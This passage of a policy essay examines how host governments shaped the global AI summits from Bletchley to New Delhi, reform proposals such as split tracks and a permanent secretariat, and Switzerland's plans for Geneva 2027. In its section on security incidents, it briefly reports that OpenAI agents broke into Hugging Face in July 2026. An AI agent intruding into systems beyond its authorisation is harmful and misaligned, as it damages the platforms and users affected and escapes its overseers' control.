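The forum they describe never fully existed. Britain had left China out of the Bletchley session on testing new models, and China signed neither of the main texts in Seoul. The Paris summit ended the chance of building such a forum. That chance was real because American leaders, Chinese experts and the heads of the big labs were all in the city that week. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions that the Chinese experts were calling for cooperation on risk.

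Events in 2026 have made his complaint more persuasive. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would back a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three set similar conditions, under which well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on terms everyone could verify. None has defined what would start or end a pause, or who would judge. Somebody would have to bring those governments and companies together to settle these questions. The summits include both the United States and China, whereas the UN Dialogue has almost no American participation and the network of institutes has no Chinese member. But for two years the summits' hosts have kept the subject out of the leaders' texts.

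The United States might have refused anyway, since it rejects global governance of AI outright. A better agenda in Paris would have allowed two more years of preparation, but might still not have led to an agreement.

### Replies to that case

Some people welcomed the change. A commentary published on eTrade for all, a site about digital trade and development, praises the turn in Paris for redirecting attention to how AI already affects jobs, economies and societies. *Building Momentum*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society, commends the New Delhi declaration for its attention to data on how people actually use AI. As part of the summit's official programme, the non-profit also held a session on monitoring AI agents, with speakers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Safety was still discussed in New Delhi, but in meetings where leaders weren't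 present. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records that a separate group met there to talk about international coordination on safety.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as defenders of the newer summits can point out, but both had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which described the risks at length. The American endorsement is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, since in the same month the United States cast one of the two votes against the UN's scientific panel.

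A better reply is that access is also a safety question. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It warns that this concentration could weaken democratic accountability and help authoritarians take control. The governments in New Delhi had much more to offer on this problem than Bletchley's signatories did.

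But cheaper access to someone else's model doesn't reduce that concentration, and may increase it. The panel distinguishes between using AI and being able to shape, inspect or audit it. Of the Indian summit's products, the Trusted AI Commons comes closest to helping with shaping, inspecting or auditing. Wider access also brings risks, since the panel expects capable models to help novices commit fraud, cyberattacks and more harmful acts.

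Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Paris had gone badly, but he argued that trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's aims would be a mistake. Putting extreme risks, economic growth and social justice into one meeting would set their supporters against each other and produce weak results on all of them. He wanted separate channels for safety, staffed by technical and security experts and confined to the most advanced models. He thought the Trump administration would find these easier to accept, since they didn't require broad regulation. Rivals could begin by cooperating on threats from criminals and other non-state groups, because China, the United States and Britain all have far more computer systems to defend than such groups do.

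Events since then support about half of this. The United States stayed in the institutes' network while voting against the UN panel, so narrow technical cooperation continued even as a broader political effort met resistance. The network has also produced usable guidance. But it is limited to friendly governments, and his hope that it would provide a link to China, perhaps through Singapore, has not been realised. Its experts also cannot decide what risk a government should refuse to accept, though they can measure how close a model is to a threshold once someone with authority has chosen one.

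### Was wider endorsement bought with weaker content?

The table compares the most that governments undertook on severe risks at each summit.

| Summit | Endorsers | Undertaking on severe risks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU | build risk-based policies at home and cooperate on them | none |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | develop proposals for shared thresholds | before the Paris summit |
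| Paris | about 60 | none | none |
| New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | none | none |

The hosts may have given up content to gain signatures, though this seems more true of New Delhi than of Paris. If France was attempting this trade, it gained little. The Paris text lost its content on severe risks, but the two countries with the strongest safety institutes still refused to sign, and most of the newcomers were smaller countries with no known objection to a sentence on severe risks. In New Delhi, the weaker text did attract the United States, Britain and China together, but India gained only signatures on a document with no commitments that anyone could break.

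El Salvador and Estonia's summary of the UN Dialogue is as general about frontier risks as the New Delhi declaration, though neither country had a champion like Mistral or Sarvam to promote. A very broad meeting of governments seems to produce general text whoever chairs it, which is evidence against attributing much of the declaration's vagueness to India's industrial aims.

More governments voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel than endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but this broad support did not keep the panel from writing about catastrophic outcomes and loss of control five months later. Those governments voted only on the panel's members, not its findings, and none is obliged to act on what it wrote. Partnership on AI has promised to track what became of the commitments from all four summits, which no host has assigned anyone to do.

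## Could the summits be run so that the host's industry does not shape the agenda?

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed several changes, most of which would take some part of the agenda away from the host. One is a small permanent secretariat, which could keep a list of the promises made at past summits, something no host has done.

### Splitting the summit in two

Under one proposal, each summit would have two tracks, Track 1 on governing the most advanced AI and Track 2 on using AI in the public interest. Track 1 might have 15 countries and the EU as members. They would qualify through their AI capabilities, experts or regulation, or because leading developers fall under their laws. A committee of members would set this track's agenda, working from a multi-year roadmap. The big AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers.

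The host would keep Track 2 and choose its subjects and most of its guests. It could fill that track with its own start-ups and data-centre sites, but it could no longer crowd out talks on severe risks, because other governments would control those talks. Velasco and colleagues also recommend concentrating any declaration on Track 1.

The secretariat would combine a few permanent staff with a team chosen by the host. It would have no power over the agenda, but it would give each new host and the other governments a record of unfinished work. France was able to let the Seoul thresholds lapse quietly partly because nobody had the job of asking about them.

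Velasco and colleagues propose that regions take turns hosting, with Track 1 members from the host region submitting bids. All the members would vote two years ahead and be encouraged to favour neutral venues. A government bidding that early can hardly know which company it will want to promote; Mistral, for example, did not exist two years before the Paris summit.

The previous, current and next hosts could plan each summit together, as the G20's "troika" does. A host that wanted to drop a subject would then have to explain why to two other governments, one of which had worked on the subject the year before.

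The plan has a large gap, because hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". Track 1 members could put severe risks on the agenda, but the host could apparently still keep any mention of those risks out of the results.

### Paris under these rules

The table applies the proposals to the main decisions about the Paris summit.

| Decision | Who made it in 2025 | Who would make it under the proposals |
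|---|---|---|
| Whether to discuss the severe-risk thresholds | France | Track 1 members |
| Whether companies report on their safety frameworks | France | Track 1 members |
| Guests for the talks on advanced AI | France | Track 1 members, using agreed criteria |
| Sessions on work, culture and public-interest AI | France | France |
| What counts as a result of the summit | France, in negotiation with others | France has the final say |
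| Speakers, investment announcements, praise for Mistral | France | France |

The changes in the first two rows would have made the most difference. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea had all agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds, and as members of Track 1 they could have insisted on at least one session about them. France could still have announced its €109 billion in investment and encouraged people to download Le Chat.

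But the United States would also have been a member, and from 20 January 2025 its government did not want to talk about existential risk. The plan from Velasco and colleagues protects the agenda from the host better than from the most powerful participant. They admit that a committee might struggle to reach consensus, and they don't say what happens if it fails.

It also wouldn't take the agenda away from governments with national champions. National AI capability is one of the criteria for Track 1, and the suggested members include France, India and the United Arab Emirates. These governments would at least be promoting different companies, so none could easily use the agenda to promote its own. But they might all prefer light rules for developers. The troika has the same limitation. For the Paris summit, it would have consisted of South Korea, France and India, all of which had AI developers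 to promote.

French officials would also have objected to Track 1 because it would bring in the market leaders, the companies their 2024 commission suspected safety rules protect. One of the memo's main co-authors worked on policy at Google DeepMind. A company like Mistral would certainly have mentioned this, though it doesn't discredit the proposal, which has 29 other authors.

### Why a host might refuse

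Velasco and colleagues concede the main counterargument, that leaders may lose interest in a summit they can't shape. But they add that the determination of the British and French leaders may explain the high-level attention in the early years as much as the loose format does.

The host also pays for the summit. Bletchley cost Britain about 43 million Swiss francs (roughly €46 million) and Paris cost France €13 million before security, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA). A finance minister might reasonably ask why the country should spend that much when a committee controls the most important part of the meeting. Leaving Track 2 to the host is a sensible answer. But a president who gets the publicity from Track 2 may give little attention to Track 1, the talks on advanced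 AI, which need heads of government most.

After the Paris summit, some European officials considered ending the series. That would also stop hosts from shaping the agenda, but the United States has largely stayed away from the UN Dialogue that might replace the summits.

### How Switzerland became the next host

Some of the proposed changes have happened without anyone adopting the plan. The Swiss papers, written in June and December 2025, describe an informal "kind of troika" among successive hosts. They also say that the current host customarily helps choose the next one, so India would decide who hosted in 2027.

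Switzerland had told Britain and France of its interest at their summits. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, made that interest public in June with *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), two years before the summit. Other countries also wanted to host, and the ministries budgeted CHF 130,000 for the campaign, including a stand at the New Delhi exhibition. They counted Switzerland's co-chairing of an Indian working group as part of it.

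This custom gives a future host a reason not to criticise the current one. If Swiss officials had objections to the New Delhi declaration, they had to weigh them against the chance to host the next summit, which India was about to award. A vote by a group of members would reduce that problem. Under the memo's rules, though, Switzerland probably couldn't have bid, because it isn't on the suggested list of Track 1 members, although few countries are better known as neutral venues.

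President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), he also said that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Governments now know the hosts about two years ahead, and three successive hosts can plan together. The summits still have no agenda committee or permanent secretariat, which would take some control from the host.

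### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

The summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". On 12 August, the Federal Council (2026) set two priorities for it: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is therefore back in a host's official aims, but the priority refers to the safe use of AI, which leaves open whether the summit will discuss how companies build and test their models.

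The Federal Council also appointed a delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, to coordinate the preparations and help identify outcomes. She is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Unlike Anne Bouverot in Paris, she doesn't come to the job from a national AI commission that included the head of a domestic developer. Her experience running a scientific institution that many governments fund and none controls may be the most useful kind for this series of summits.

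Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told a business audience in September that the summit's main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Bouverot had told French deputies much the same about promoting France. The internal papers also put demonstrating Swiss excellence in AI first among the summit's goals, and cite France as proof that a summit can stimulate the host's economy. Swiss companies and researchers are to fill most of the "innovation" half of the theme, while the government's own work belongs under "trust".

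Another goal in those papers is to protect Geneva as a home for international organisations. The two ministries worried that UN headquarters wanted to move digital policy to New York, and that Gulf and European countries were trying to attract such bodies to their own cities. International cooperation is itself an industry in Geneva, with jobs and office buildings, so the host's industrial interest here favours more cooperation. A summit that produced lasting work on AI governance would benefit that industry, much as a safety summit suited Britain.

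How much cooperation on rules Switzerland wants is a separate question. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that Rösti welcomes international governance of AI if it is "minimal". La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he spoke for about forty countries at the UN Dialogue in July and named the threats as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. These threats are serious, but none is specific to the most advanced systems.

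### Sponsors and a small budget

The main event of Switzerland's summit in Geneva should cost about CHF 6 million, far less than Bletchley. The plan in 2025 was to invite ministers rather than presidents and prime ministers, which saves several million francs in security. AI for Good, a large annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency, takes place in Geneva the same week, and Switzerland hopes to share its visitors and exhibition space. The Swiss ministries thought a summit of ministers would attract less attention, but that this would matter less for Switzerland than for a country with a powerful president. Their plan is a small test of the claim that hosts need a leader who is personally invested in the summit.

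A small public budget makes outside money more important. By December 2025 the ministries had pledges of CHF 2.5 million, nearly half of the planned budget at the time, from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and others. Their draft offer to sponsors had four levels:

| Level | Minimum (CHF) | Place in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 250,000 | a panellist in the official programme, plus an event of its own alongside |
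| Silver | 75,000 | an event of its own alongside |
| Bronze | 25,000 | none, but a small exhibition stand |
| Light | 5,000 | none |

Gold sponsors would also get two places at a VIP dinner. In August, the Federal Council ruled that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The draft predates this rule, and officials may have changed it since. If they haven't, a company could still buy a seat on an official panel but could not choose what the panel discusses. Even so, the rule is stricter than anything known from Paris or New Delhi.

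But it covers only sponsors. The French and Indian governments didn't need anyone to pay them to promote AI companies, and neither would the Swiss. The December budget has CHF 575,000 for communication and visibility and CHF 85,000 for the working groups that prepare the summit's content. Civil servants do much of that preparation on their normal salaries, so comparing the two figures is somewhat unfair.

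Companies can also seek influence in ways other than sponsorship. About 30 of the 246 members of parliament formed a group on AI this autumn, before a public consultation on Swiss AI rules. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that the American software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, support the group. Its members reasonably want to learn how AI works in practice before they legislate, but the sponsorship rule does not cover who teaches them.

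### Apertus, a model without shareholders

Switzerland has its own language model, but no equivalent of Mistral. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was not close to the frontier. Mistral and Sarvam also release the weights of many models, but the Apertus team published the training data and code too, so outsiders can check what the model was trained on and how.

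Unlike a commercial champion, Apertus has no investors or valuation. Anyone can use it for free, including foreign competitors, so a host that promotes it doesn't direct much revenue to a particular firm. Strict transparency rules would even suit it, because its developers already publish what commercial labs keep secret.

Universities still have an interest in winning grants, computing time and prestige. The president of ETH Zurich offered to help the ministries raise money for the summit, and the June 2025 paper presented Apertus, then in training, as a Swiss contribution to trustworthy AI. Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company, gives business customers access to Apertus and had told the ministries it was interested in supporting the event. An agenda about "trust" would make Apertus look good, just as testing in more languages did for Sarvam. Unlike that testing, a transparency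 standard written around Apertus would also let outsiders inspect other developers' models.

The Swiss government has also been less eager than its parliament to build up sovereign AI. Both chambers backed a motion for a sovereign digital infrastructure that the Federal Council had opposed, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026). Sovereign AI has still come up in preparations for the summit. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced a conference in November as an official "Road to Geneva" event, citing American export controls on frontier models as one reason for holding it. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) suggested in a preparatory text that Swiss researchers and companies develop tools to present at the summit, which would both help poorer countries and advertise Swiss innovation.

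### Have the security incidents changed the agenda?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers share AI models. The Federal Council set its priorities for the Geneva summit the following month. Its press release doesn't mention the break-in, and the phrase "safe use" could have appeared in any year. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official summit page, says the framework should stay open to developments in the field, so there is room to add the subject.

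Politicians have since pushed in that direction. In September, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reported that 22 heads of state and government wanted stricter international oversight of the most capable AI. Members of all the groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, then asked for the summit to focus on global AI risks, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported on 2 October. They want Switzerland to lead on minimum standards for the most powerful models.

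A separate motion by Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues went further and would have the government use Geneva to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks. The Federal Council shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). But Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, writes that the government now recommends accepting the cross-party motion, after hesitating at first. He is a Green member of the National Council and backs the cross-party motion, so he has reason to sound encouraging.

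Gerhard Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, and he wants AI models tested independently rather than by the companies that make them. He would like Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to do some of that testing, and he proposes a "CERN for AI" to which Switzerland would contribute Apertus and its Alps supercomputer. Even the strongest Swiss case for discussing severe risks thus includes a good deal of promotion for Swiss institutions, and here the promotion and the safety work would depend on each other.

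His column argues from how quickly AI systems are improving and doesn't mention Hugging Face. The incident may have made his colleagues more willing to sign, since the motions came within months of it, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Members of parliament have clearly influenced the government a little, and the Oxford plan gave them no role. A host's own legislature can question ministers in public and affect their budget, which no troika can do.

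### The Emirates in 2028

The United Arab Emirates will be a harder case because its state and AI companies overlap far more than those of any previous host. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, has chaired both G42, the best-known Emirati AI company, and MGX, the investment fund behind the campus at Fouju. G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded MGX in 2024.

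G42 has at least published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, so an Emirati summit could still address safety. But the government would be hosting a discussion of rules for companies that it owns or that are chaired by one of its central figures, so banning sponsors from influencing the agenda would achieve little. An agenda set by other governments would help more, and Switzerland, as the next member of the informal troika, could propose one before it hands over in June 2027.
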